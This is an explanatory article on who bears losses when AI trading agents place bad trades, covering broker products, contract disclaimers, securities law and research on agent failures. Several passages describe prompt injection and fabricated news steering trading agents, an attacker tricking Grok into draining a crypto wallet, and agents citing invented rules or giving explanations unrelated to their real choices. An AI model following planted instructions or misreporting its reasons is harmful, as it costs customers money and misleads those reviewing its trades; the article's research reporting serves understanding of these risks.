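# Who bears the loss when an AI agent trades a customer's money badly

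## What is an AI trading agent, and who stands behind a trade?

An AI trading agent is software that uses a language model to decide on orders and can place them in a live brokerage account. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and can also operate other software when connected to it. A customer types an instruction in ordinary English, such as "buy $200 of Ford stock," and the agent looks up prices and works out an order. Depending on the approval setting, the agent then either sends the order or holds it until the customer agrees.

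In mid-2025, brokers that serve ordinary investors offered almost no way to trade through an AI agent. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026. By 2 November, seven of the 14 brokers covered by Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, ran an official connection for outside agents. When such an agent loses money, the customer, the broker, the company that made the model, and sometimes a company that sold the agent its data may all have contributed to the trade. American law has no single rule for dividing the loss among them, so it matters what each controlled.

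### One order, from sentence to market

Inskip linked a funded account at Interactive Brokers, a large American broker, to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Inskip told Claude that USO, a fund that follows the price of oil, would reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to choose an expiry date, build a "bull call spread" and draft the order. A bull call spread is a pair of options. The investor buys the right to purchase shares in the fund at one price, here $130, and sells someone else the right to purchase them at a higher price, here $140. The pair cost about $2.80 a share, or $280 for a standard contract on 100 shares. The investor can lose no more than that, and can collect at most $10 a share.

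So far the customer had controlled everything: the wording, the choice of model and the decision to link the account. Anthropic's model then found USO trading at $127.66, compared options expiring on 14 and 21 August, and picked the later date. The broker had no influence over that choice. If a customer gives the agent an extra source of information, such as a paid feed of options data, another company, the tool provider, also controls part of what the model reads.

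The model reached the account through a connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is an open standard for linking AI models to outside services. A broker that runs an MCP server offers a fixed list of actions, such as reading a balance or placing an order, and any model the customer has authorised can request them.

The broker usually writes that list, and so sets the outer limits of what the agent can do. Webull, for example, lets customers cap the size of an order and restrict the agent to certain shares. Interactive Brokers' standard list lets an agent draft an order but not send it. Claude's draft therefore appeared under a separate tab in the broker's trading program, with a limit price of $2.80 and two buttons, one to reject it and one to review and submit it. A few brokers leave part of this step to the customer. For example, tastytrade supplies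 the code for a server, which the customer builds and runs.

Once the customer or the agent submits an order, the broker's systems process it. At Robinhood, the American trading app that has gone furthest in offering agents to the general public, Robinhood Financial is the broker, and its sister company Robinhood Securities handles clearing, the exchange of cash and securities that completes a trade. Robinhood sends its customers' orders to trading firms and exchanges. According to The Information, it charges no commission on shares and earns its money from the payments it receives for those orders, so it earns money from agents' trading whether the trades make or lose money. Once the market has filled an order, the customer generally cannot take it back.

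The word "agent" is awkward here because it had a legal meaning long before software companies used it. In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal as if the principal had done it. A stockbroker who carries out a client's order is an agent in this sense, but a language model is not, because it is not a legal person and cannot enter an agreement, hold money or pay damages. The parties who can owe anything for the USO trade are the customer, Interactive Brokers, Anthropic, any tool provider and anyone who tampered with the agent.

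### Three arrangements

The same steps can belong to different companies, and three arrangements cover most of what investors can now use.

With a *connected agent*, the customer links another company's model to their brokerage account. Robinhood opened its platform to such agents on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer opens and funds. At first it could trade only shares, but it can now trade options and crypto as well. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can also read the balances, positions and order history of every Robinhood account the customer holds. It can send orders without asking unless the customer turns on approvals, a setting Robinhood was still rolling out for connected agents in early November.

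Interactive Brokers was more cautious. On 1 June it made Claude available across its 4.75 million customer accounts and required the client to approve every order. On 21 October it added an optional autonomous mode, which it listed as still planned for US clients. To qualify, a customer must approve at least ten AI-drafted trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The agent may then trade without approval, but only with cash the customer has moved into a separate part of the account. eToro also gives outside agents their own sub-account, starting at $200, but not in the United States.

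Robinhood classes its agent accounts as self-directed. In a *self-directed account* the customer chooses the trades and the broker only carries them out, so the broker owes the customer comparatively little if a trade turns out badly. The label fits the Interactive Brokers order well, because Inskip saw the draft and decided whether to send it. It fits less well when an agent picks a share and buys it while the customer is asleep, and Robinhood tells customers that the product works differently from traditional self-directed investing.

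A *broker-supplied agent* is one that the broker offers inside its own app, usually running on another company's model. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which lets a customer name an agent, open a dedicated account for it and choose a model from a menu. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the menu held two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood itself promised the agents only "soon" and to eligible US customers. In November Inskip found that the rollout was still under way. Approvals are on by default for these agents. Customers can also subscribe to data and tools from outside firms, including Nasdaq and the options-data company Unusual Whales, mostly for $5 to $10 a month. These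 firms are tool providers in the sense used above, chosen by the broker.

Public, a smaller American broker, also offers a trading agent. The customer describes a strategy in plain language and approves it once, and the agent then trades without asking again.

In these products the broker chooses which models to offer, builds the software around them and sets the defaults. A customer with a connected agent does these things alone or gets them from an AI company. The broker's role raises the question of whether it is recommending trades. A *recommendation* is a communication that a reasonable person would take as a call to make a particular trade. Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires a broker who makes a recommendation to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. Roberts reports that Robinhood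 says hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on an agent's suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a friend usually doesn't have permission to place the order and isn't usually chosen by the broker.

The oldest of the three is the *robo-adviser*, a registered investment adviser that manages clients' portfolios by algorithm. Robinhood also has one, called Robinhood Strategies, run by an affiliate registered with the SEC. It charges a small percentage fee and had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April 2026. Because the firm has agreed to manage the money, it owes the client a *fiduciary duty*, meaning it must take proper care over the client's investments and put the client's interests ahead of its own. A robo-adviser's customer may know less about each trade than an AI trading agent's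 customer, yet have a much stronger claim if the firm manages the money badly, because the claim depends on what the firm agreed to do.

For both kinds of AI agent, who gives the final go-ahead for a trade can vary. The table shows how things stood in early November 2026, based on Inskip's tests and Chmiel's survey.

| Product | Arrangement | Who sends the order | Where the agent can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
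| Interactive Brokers, standard link | Connected | The customer | The one account the customer authorises |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous mode | Connected | The agent, once the customer qualifies | A cash-funded partition |
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Connected | The agent, unless the customer turns approvals on | A separate account |
| eToro Agent Portfolios (not in the US) | Connected | The agent | A sub-account, from $200 |
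| Public, MCP link | Connected | The agent | Dedicated account optional |
| Public Agentic Brokerage | Broker-supplied | The agent, after the customer approves the strategy | Dedicated account optional |
| Robinhood Agents | Broker-supplied | The customer approves each trade, unless approvals are off | A separate account |

### How many people use them

Robinhood's figures show quick growth from nothing. Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and over 150,000 customers had one by 29 September, according to the company's own announcement. The latest count is about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading, which Finder, a comparison site, attributes to Robinhood. (That the robo-adviser's assets also come to $1.6 billion is a coincidence: one figure counts money held and the other counts purchases and sales.)

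The accounts hold modest sums. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put the total at over $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). If that figure and the count of 200,000 customers date from roughly the same time, the average is around $1,250 per customer. Robinhood holds nearly $400 billion for its customers in all, so agents control less than 0.1% of it. Tenev pointed out that the accounts start empty and customers have to choose to move money in. In July a Robinhood product executive told The Information that customers were mostly experimenting, some by setting one agent against another to see which did better.

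Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, a number that has been widely repeated. Roberts wrote that agents were transacting that often, but checking a price or a balance is also a tool use. The total comes to about 200 uses a day for each customer with an agent account, most of which are presumably not trades.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose the USO trade loses the full $280. Who might owe the customer anything depends first on why.

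The most common reason for a loss will be an ordinary bad bet, in which the agent did what the customer wanted and the price went the wrong way. Inskip calculated that USO had roughly a one in five chance of reaching $140 in the time allowed, so the fund would usually fall short of the target even if nobody made a mistake. The investor normally bears such a loss because the investor would have kept any gain, and nobody promised that the price would rise. If brokers had to refund losing trades while customers kept the winning ones, customers could gamble at the brokers' expense. A fall in price is also not evidence that anyone did anything wrong. The exception is when a firm carelessly advised on the trade or managed the account. The complaint is then about the advice or management, and the fall in price only measures the damage.

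A confused agent misreads the instruction or acts on wrong facts, with no attacker involved. For example, it might buy 200 shares of Ford when the customer asked for $200 worth. The customer either never chose the losing trade or chose it based on false information, and can blame the model provider, or the broker if the broker supplied the agent. The provider or broker can in turn blame a vague instruction, or point out that the customer clicked through an approval screen.

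In a technical malfunction, the model may have interpreted everything correctly, but another part of the chain fails. A connection might drop halfway, so that the same order goes through twice, or a cancellation might never arrive. The natural candidate to pay is the company that ran the failed part. This is often the broker, but a customer who runs the connector at home may have no one else to hold responsible.

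A hijacked agent follows an outside attacker's instructions instead of the customer's. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides a command in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a document the customer has asked it to summarise. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer but will often be impossible to find, so the dispute becomes which of the remaining parties should have prevented the trade.

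Real cases will not always be so easy to classify, and Inskip's order is an example. Claude preferred the later expiry date partly because it gave "an extra week of time for the same cost". The agent had followed the instruction and its prices were right, but for a bull call spread this reasoning was backwards. If USO had reached $140 on 13 August, the spread with the later date would have been worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier one about $8.30, a difference of $200 on a single contract. A customer would say the agent was confused, while a broker would say the bet paid less than it might have. The broker would probably have the better argument, since the customer had asked the agent to choose the date and could review the choice before submitting the order.

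To decide which group a loss belongs to, someone has to reconstruct what the customer asked for and what the agent did. Robinhood says its support staff can review both. But the customer talks to a connected agent in another company's software, and the broker's records would ordinarily begin with the request that reached its server.

If the customer and the broker still disagree, a court will seldom hear the case. American brokerage contracts normally commit both sides to *arbitration*, a private hearing before one or more arbitrators whose decision is binding and very hard to appeal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that writes and enforces brokers' rules under the SEC's supervision, runs most of these hearings. The company that made a connected agent's model is not ordinarily a party to the brokerage contract, so a customer who blames both that company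 and the broker may have to pursue them in two places.

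## How do trading agents lose money?

A firm's liability for a loss often depends on whether it could have foreseen what went wrong, and the customer has to prove what went wrong. The evidence on both points is recent. Since 2025 researchers have given language-model agents real or simulated money to trade with, and have attacked them in tests to see what makes them trade badly. A few agents have also lost money in public.

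### Real money in a crypto market

One of the largest tests with real money ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that members of the public funded with ether, a cryptocurrency. An agent running on Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, controlled each account and chose to buy, sell or wait about every five minutes. The owner could adjust five sliders, including risk and trade size, and write a strategy in plain language, but could not pick the trades. The agents could buy only 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend on how much attention they get.

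Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account ended with about 49 cents for each dollar put in. But as a group, the owners withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so the larger accounts probably lost less or held money that the agent never traded. The market was also harsh, because each trade cost 2.3% and the organisers regularly eliminated the weakest token. People could not trade there themselves, so nobody knows whether the owners would have done better.

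DX Research Group, the company behind the test, opened a second system in June that does allow a comparison. Its users have created between 500 and 600 agents, most of them with $10,000 of simulated money, to trade perpetual futures at live prices. These are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. By 26 July the agents had lost a combined $217,000. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, against 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so it may overstate how well ordinary traders do, but the simulation left out some real trading costs, which makes the agents' results look better than they should.

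The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move, but much of the loss came from how they placed their bets. They typically borrowed enough to make each bet five times the size of the stake, whether markets were calm or volatile. When losses on a borrowed position nearly use up the stake, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called liquidation. Only 205 of 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they made up 74% of the gross loss. Most of them had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum and a strategy of buying whatever had been rising, a combination used in about 11% of all positions. The user chose those settings, but the company decided what the slider did and how high users could set it.

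The company also influenced the trades in less visible ways. Each agent saw a short list of contracts, including the three that had risen most, and 46.5% of the agents' new positions were in contracts on the list, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-biggest riser about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but was not on the list. There were also software faults. Automatic exit orders, which close a position at a set gain or loss, improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, but in one 48-hour window an error left 24 of 35 new positions without them. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that had already been deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

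DX Research Group found some faults before the first system opened. Its paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that 57% of sell decisions in testing cited trading rules the agent had made up. Rewording the standing instructions cut the share to 3%. A firm that can find and mostly fix such an error in testing would have trouble later claiming it was unforeseeable.

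### Shares

Brokerage customers mostly trade shares, which are less volatile than memecoins, and agents have done better with them. In *StockBench* (2025), a four-month test, most models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding, and several returned more than 2%. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account used fixed rules in place of the system's language models, so its gain is weak evidence of how well such models trade.

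Results also vary widely between models. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test, the same agent lost 38.72% trading Tesla shares with one of OpenAI's models and gained 21.91% with one of Google's. The difference might reflect skill or luck. Wang (2026) tried to tell them apart in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Wang gave agents a simulated $100,000 and 56 large American companies to choose from, and replayed three periods of market history: a rally, a slow fall, and a crash followed by a rebound. The agents saw each news headline only after its publication time.

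Wang tested six models in 91 runs, and none showed a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return left after subtracting what the market and common investing styles would have earned. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance element in its answers, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Wang used small and mid-size models. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did no better than Qwen models that cost a fraction as much to run, though stronger models might do better in Wang's test.

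A customer will find it hard to argue that a loss alone shows a defect, since an identical agent could easily have finished several points higher or lower. An agent looks much more like a faulty product if it ignores a clear limit that it is able to follow. Some agents can follow such limits. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30.3 points. The customer's argument is weaker if their instructions conflict. In DX Research Group's second system, agents often traded far more than the frequency slider allowed because the user's written strategy called for it.

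A trade can also be bad even when the agent explains it well. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest, begun in November 2025, in which agents traded American shares every hour with $10,000 of simulated money each. Models that could explain finance well often struggled to trade profitably. This matters to customers who approve each order, because the agent's explanation may be most of what they have to go on.

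### Planted news and false records

Because a trading agent has to act on what it reads, an outsider can influence its trades by planting text for it to read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested this with about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks. Planted instructions, the usual form of prompt injection, changed the agent's decision 14% of the time, while fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. The agent typically committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power in the direction the attacker wanted.

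These figures measure changed decisions, and a customer's loss would depend on where the price went next. Wang and Saxena's main agent also ran on a small, older model, although OpenAI's larger GPT-5 was no better at resisting false reports. The attack success rate fell to 9% when several agents reported to a single agent that made the final decision. A customer could cite that result to argue that a firm should have done more.

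Fabricated news also makes manipulation hard to prove, because an agent instructed to trade on the news breaks none of its rules when it trades on a false story. In the records, the trade looks like an ordinary bad bet unless someone can show where the story came from and that it was false.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) corrupted trading agents' own records. They replayed one month of trading in about 100 large American companies and gave each agent $5,000. False entries in one agent's trading history cut its return from 7.81% to 1.88%. Another agent, given wrong information about its holdings, kept increasing its bet against a rising market and finished with $1,928.82. A different agent, also misinformed about its holdings, earned 9.83% by taking bigger risks, which was more than it had earned with correct information.

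The 61% loss is too large to put down to chance. The fall from 7.81% to 1.88% is less convincing, because Wang found a gap of about that size between identical runs, though over longer periods. An attacker would need access to the agent's files or connections to do any of this. A bug that reports the wrong balance is more likely than an attack, and the agent would react to it in the same way.

### Two emptied wallets

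Outside the laboratory, the best-documented losses involve crypto wallets. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Two days after the launch, a user on X asked for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send tokens worth about $300 but sent its entire holding, roughly 53 million tokens.

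Sources disagree about the size of the loss. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, puts it at $441,000, as does SolanaFloor. The crypto news site ForkLog puts it at about $250,000, as does Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026), which cites the agent's own account. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes for only $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many. Pash had not paid for the tokens. A tribunal asked to compensate the owner could justify any of several figures.

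Accounts of the cause differ too. In the OECD entry, the cause is a misread request. Pash said the software crashed and that, after the restart, the agent had no memory of the tens of millions of tokens it already owned, so it mistook its whole balance for the small amount it had just bought. The fault seems to lie in the model on the first account and in the surrounding software on the second. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention did push up the token's price.

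The other wallet was linked to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the spring of 2026 an attacker tricked Grok and Bankrbot, an automated crypto service, into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports the lower figure. It adds that Bankr, the company behind the service, says it has recovered about 80% of the money and that the remaining 20% is in dispute. Bankr's founder said that Grok's account on X had sole control of the wallet and that nobody at xAI administered it. Anyone who brings a claim over a wallet like this must first establish whose money it was.

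Both losses were transfers. A blockchain transfer is final, so the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. If an agent that can only trade in a brokerage account buys $2,000 of Ford shares instead of $200, the customer still owns the shares and can sell them. The loss is the cost of selling, plus any fall in the price before the customer notices. It can still be severe if the agent trades with borrowed money or buys options, which can become worthless within days.

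Public reports of comparable losses in brokerage accounts are hard to find. The products are new and hold little money, and a Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seem to use their agent accounts mainly for research. Disputes are also likely to go to private arbitration. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that brokerage agents are safe.

In its *AI Agent Agreement*, Robinhood warned employees who tested its own agent that the agent might misinterpret prompts, fabricate output or disconnect. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that FINRA had already warned brokers about agents that exceed what the user intended. Lichtenberg also quotes researchers who argue that better models will make failures rarer but never rule them out.

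### What the records can prove

Who holds the records of a trade depends on who supplied the agent. When Robinhood's employees tested its agent, Robinhood kept the prompts and the agent's output, memory and actions. Anthropic, whose model ran the agent at that stage, processed the same prompts on its own systems and had to delete them on terms agreed with Robinhood. The terms for the public may differ, but a broker that supplies the agent can hold nearly all the records of a trade.

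With a connected agent, the customer's instruction and the agent's reply are stored in the model provider's systems and the customer's chat history, not in the broker's records. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* says every order appears in the account's activity list. That list proves that a trade took place and when, but the reason for the trade is in the conversation, and a customer who deletes that conversation may be destroying the best evidence. If the customer runs the connector at home, its logs exist only if the customer kept them.

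For every decision in the memecoin test, DX Research Group saved the owner's settings, the exact text the model received, its reasoning and reply, the account balance, and the final transaction. An investigator can use these records to distinguish a vague instruction from a misreading, or from a correct order that the software rejected. These cases would look alike in the broker's statement alone. In the *TradeTrap* tests of wrong holdings, for instance, the log of executed trades was accurate throughout, but the information the agent received was wrong. An investigator would find the error only by comparing that information with the log.

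Even a complete record may not show why the agent made a trade. DX Research Group rebuilt real trading situations, swapped the names of the tokens, and tested several models on them in 18,560 calls. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their written explanations cited market data. A model's stated reason may therefore have little to do with what drove its choice. Wang used a more reliable method, comparing hundreds of decisions with the exact information behind each, and found that the agents favoured stocks with positive news. But this method needs many decisions, and a customer in a dispute may have only one.

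Running the agent again may not reproduce the disputed trade. Barton and colleagues gave models each situation three times and required them to trade. Claude Fable 5 changed what it traded, or whether it bet on a rise or a fall, in 35% of situations, and the Qwen models did so in at least 90%. An expert witness who repeated the customer's prompt could estimate how often the model makes a particular mistake, but could not show that the mistake explains the disputed trade.

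## What do customers agree to when they turn an agent on?

Even a customer who can prove what went wrong has to overcome the terms they accepted when they turned the agent on, which put almost every loss on the customer. Courts and arbitrators will enforce many of these terms, but a broker cannot use a contract to escape its duties under securities law, and a few of the clauses read almost like attempts to do so.

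### Connecting an outside agent

Customers who connect an outside AI agent to Robinhood authorise it to view their account data and place trades. They also accept a disclosure that reads, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent for execution." Robinhood adds that it is not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions, and that customers must watch their positions and make sure the agent works as intended. On its help pages, Robinhood treats every investment decision as the customer's own, including those an agent makes without asking.

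Robinhood also states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents." Most of this is true of an agent the customer found elsewhere, since Robinhood does not run Claude or ChatGPT. The word "recommend" matters most, because a recommendation would trigger Regulation Best Interest. Robinhood does keep some oversight, since its support staff can review disputed trades.

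Taken literally, "all risk" covers an order sent twice because of a fault in Robinhood's own connector. But the warnings around the phrase concern the agent's failings, such as misread instructions and outdated information, so a customer could argue that "all risk" covers only those. Courts tend to read an unclear standard contract against the company that drafted it. The US Supreme Court did so with a brokerage agreement in *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995).

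Lawyers at the American firm Husch Blackwell read the phrase more broadly, suggesting on LexBlog that it makes the customer responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. That might be true between the customer and Robinhood, but the SEC and criminal prosecutors are not parties to the contract, so it cannot stop them from pursuing whoever they think broke the law.

Interactive Brokers' standard link has a firmer safeguard. On its client page, *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the company promises that "Instructions never become orders automatically." If a draft reached the market without the customer's approval, the customer could point to that promise. But approving an order can hurt the customer later, because anyone who approves an order based on a misread instruction has, at least on paper, seen the mistake and accepted it.

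### Using the broker's own agent

A broker that supplies the agent cannot plausibly deny involvement with it, so it relies more on its contract to limit its liability. The fullest published example is Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*. Once the customer approves a strategy, Public trades without warning the customer or waiting for approval of each trade, and nobody can cancel or reverse a completed trade. The customer must check completed trades promptly. If one looks wrong, the customer should contact support but must also act at once to limit the loss, for example by pausing the agent. Public could therefore argue that a customer who noticed an error late caused part of the loss.

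Under its liability clause, Public pays nothing for damage related to "Content" and caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. The definition of Content includes the tool's "interpretations" of what the customer typed, so the full exclusion applies instead of the cap when an agent misreads an instruction. Public also accepts no responsibility for trades that go wrong because of bad data from outside firms.

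The customer must also cover Public's losses and legal fees from any claim related to the customer's use of the service, with no exception for Public's own mistakes. Read literally, this term could make a customer who sued over a bad trade pay for Public's defence. But New York law governs the agreement, and in *Hooper Associates v. AGS Computers* (1989) the state's highest court held that a general promise of this kind does not cover a lawsuit between the two parties unless they made that intention unmistakably clear.

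The contract authorises the broker to carry out the customer's instructions, so a customer can argue that they never agreed to a trade outside those instructions.

Robinhood's public contract for its own agent is harder to find. At the end of October, Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* listed dozens of agreements, none with "agent" in its title. The company revised its main customer agreement on 30 September, the day after it announced Robinhood Agents, and may have put the terms there. The closest public text is the agreement employees had to accept to test the agent before its release. Customers' terms may be different, perhaps milder, because the testers were using unfinished software.

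With the approval setting off, the agent's scheduled tasks could place trades as often as every minute. Robinhood warned that the setting might not work during testing and held testers responsible for the trades anyway. Turning approvals back on or disabling the agent stopped only new instructions. Orders Robinhood had already received stayed binding, and it had no obligation to cancel or unwind them.

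Testers also agreed that nothing the agent produced or did was a recommendation, and that the agent only carried out strategies they had set up themselves. Robinhood attributed the output to the outside model. That is only partly convincing, because Robinhood built the tools and interface around the model and chose the model during testing.

Robinhood's public page for Robinhood Agents repeats the disclosure it wrote for connected agents, including the statement that it does not supervise or monitor them. Finder takes this to cover the in-app agents as well. If so, the statement describes them poorly, because Robinhood kept logs from its testing programme partly for compliance monitoring. A customer could cite similar logs to dispute the disclaimer.

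The testing agreement's liability clause says Robinhood does not pay for indirect or consequential damages, "including loss of profits, loss of data, or investment losses." This could exclude every investment loss or only indirect ones. A customer whose agent bought the wrong share would argue that the loss was direct. Apart from claiming direct damages, the customer's only remedy is to stop using the agent, unless the main customer agreement provides another. That agreement prevails if the two conflict, and testers kept all their rights as customers, so the exclusion protects Robinhood less than its wording suggests.

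Robinhood (2026) used almost the same liability clause for Cortex Assistant, an AI helper for subscribers to its Gold plan. Cortex can fill in an order, but no trade goes through until the customer taps a confirmation button. It also cannot read the open internet, which blocks the easiest way to plant instructions in it. These limits make Cortex safer, but customers have no better right to compensation. Neither tool passes complaints on to Robinhood, so typing "you bought the wrong stock" into the chat does not count as a formal complaint.

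### The model provider's terms

A customer who connects an outside agent also has a contract with the company that runs the model. The terms described here were in force at the end of 2025, before most brokers opened accounts to agents, and both companies may have changed them since.

Anthropic's consumer terms covered Claude's actions as well as its text, and instructed users to check both independently before relying on them. They also barred users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities, on the ground that Anthropic is neither a broker nor a registered investment adviser. If that ban still stands, many people break it the first time their Claude trading agent places an order. Anthropic would have trouble enforcing it against them, because the connection to Interactive Brokers runs through Claude's own marketplace of certified connectors (Chmiel 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens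 Accounts to Claude*).

OpenAI's terms told users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Its usage policies prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" in areas such as finance without human review. A customer who lets an agent trade their savings without approving the trades might break that rule, though letting it buy $50 of shares probably would not.

Anthropic limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous six months, whichever was greater. OpenAI used the same formula but counted twelve months of payments. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, both less than the $280 at stake in Inskip's single options trade.

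With a broker-supplied agent, the customer may have no contract with the model provider. In Robinhood's testing programme, for example, Anthropic's data agreement was with Robinhood. A customer without such a contract is not bound by the provider's liability cap, but also has no contractual promise from the provider to enforce.

| Terms | Approval of each trade | Who must catch the agent's errors | What the company limits |
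|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, connected agents | Optional, where available | Customer | All losses from the agent's decisions |
| Robinhood, own agent (employee test) | While the setting is on | Customer | Investment losses, perhaps only indirect ones |
| Robinhood, Cortex Assistant | Always | Customer | Investment losses, perhaps only indirect ones |
| Public, own agent | Once, when the strategy starts | Customer | Pays nothing for misread instructions; caps most other claims at 12 months' fees |
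| Anthropic, late 2025 | Left to the customer | Customer | Pays at most $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, late 2025 | Human review for high-stakes decisions | Customer | Pays at most $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |

### How far the clauses hold

The terms are least open to challenge where they restate the rule that would apply without them. A clause about market risk does this, because an investor in a self-directed account already bears the risk that prices will fall.

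Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main American statute on brokers and trading, voids any contract term that binds someone to waive compliance with the Act, with SEC rules made under it, or with the rules of bodies such as FINRA. A broker therefore cannot use a contract to avoid Regulation Best Interest, its duty to supervise its own business, or its duty to seek the best price reasonably available for an order.

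One clause in Robinhood's testing agreement looks vulnerable to section 29(a), under which a customer cannot excuse a broker from giving a disclosure that a rule requires. Testers accepted that an agent trading alone might leave them without quotes, disclosures or confirmations, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law," and gave up any claim about it. Robinhood would probably argue that the same information was available elsewhere in the account, so it never failed to deliver anything.

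"Not investment advice" clauses are harder to attack under Section 29(a), which protects only duties that exist. A broker that has made no recommendation has no best-interest duty to waive. But whether it has made one depends on how a reasonable customer would understand the communication, and the clause is at most one piece of evidence.

The contract matters most for the agent's own mistakes, which are neither market risk nor, by themselves, breaches of the broker's regulatory duties. Brokers specifically warn that agents misread instructions, and no securities rule requires them to guarantee that an agent will understand one. A customer whose only complaint is that the agent misunderstood will therefore probably lose because of the disclaimer. The customer has a better case if the broker also breached its own duty. For example, SEC rules require brokers with direct access to exchanges to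 have automatic checks that block clearly mistaken orders, and the broker itself must control those checks. If an agent turned a $200 order into a $200,000 one and the broker had no such check, the customer's agreement to assume "all risk" would not excuse the broker's breach.

Section 29(a) does not let the customer avoid arbitration. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the section preserves the duties in the Act but not the right to have a court enforce them. Under FINRA Rule 2268, however, brokers' arbitration agreements may not contradict FINRA's rules, stop a customer from filing a claim, or limit the arbitrators' power to make an award.

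A customer could argue that a liability cap limits what arbitrators can award. The argument suits Robinhood's testing agreement, which Robinhood made part of the customer agreement that contains the arbitration clause. It suits Public's contract less well, because that contract has no arbitration clause and is with Public Holdings, an affiliate of the broker. Either company would probably reply that its cap defines what it owes and leaves the arbitrators free to award that amount.

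State contract law also lets a court or arbitrator refuse to enforce an *unconscionable* term, meaning one too unfair to uphold. Under New York law, a term is generally unconscionable only if the bargaining process was unfair and the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. Public's exclusion of every loss from a misread instruction is one-sided, but an unfair process would be harder to show, because the customer chose an optional product, received plain warnings and could have gone to another broker.

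Gross negligence, which is close to recklessness, may be a better argument in serious cases. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), which involved an alarm company that failed to pass on fire signals, New York's highest court held that a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence or to limit the damages to a token sum. One misread order would not qualify. But suppose a broker found in testing, as the company behind the memecoin agents did, that more than half of its agent's sell decisions cited invented rules. If the broker released the agent without fixing this, its disclaimer might not protect it.

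Customers have fewer legal protections against the model providers. California law governed Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025. It does not let companies disclaim responsibility for fraud, deliberate injury or breaking the law, but it usually lets them cap liability for ordinary carelessness. Section 29(a) may not help either, because a company that only supplies software has few duties under the Exchange Act to waive. The Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled whether firms that enable autonomous trading could count as brokers.

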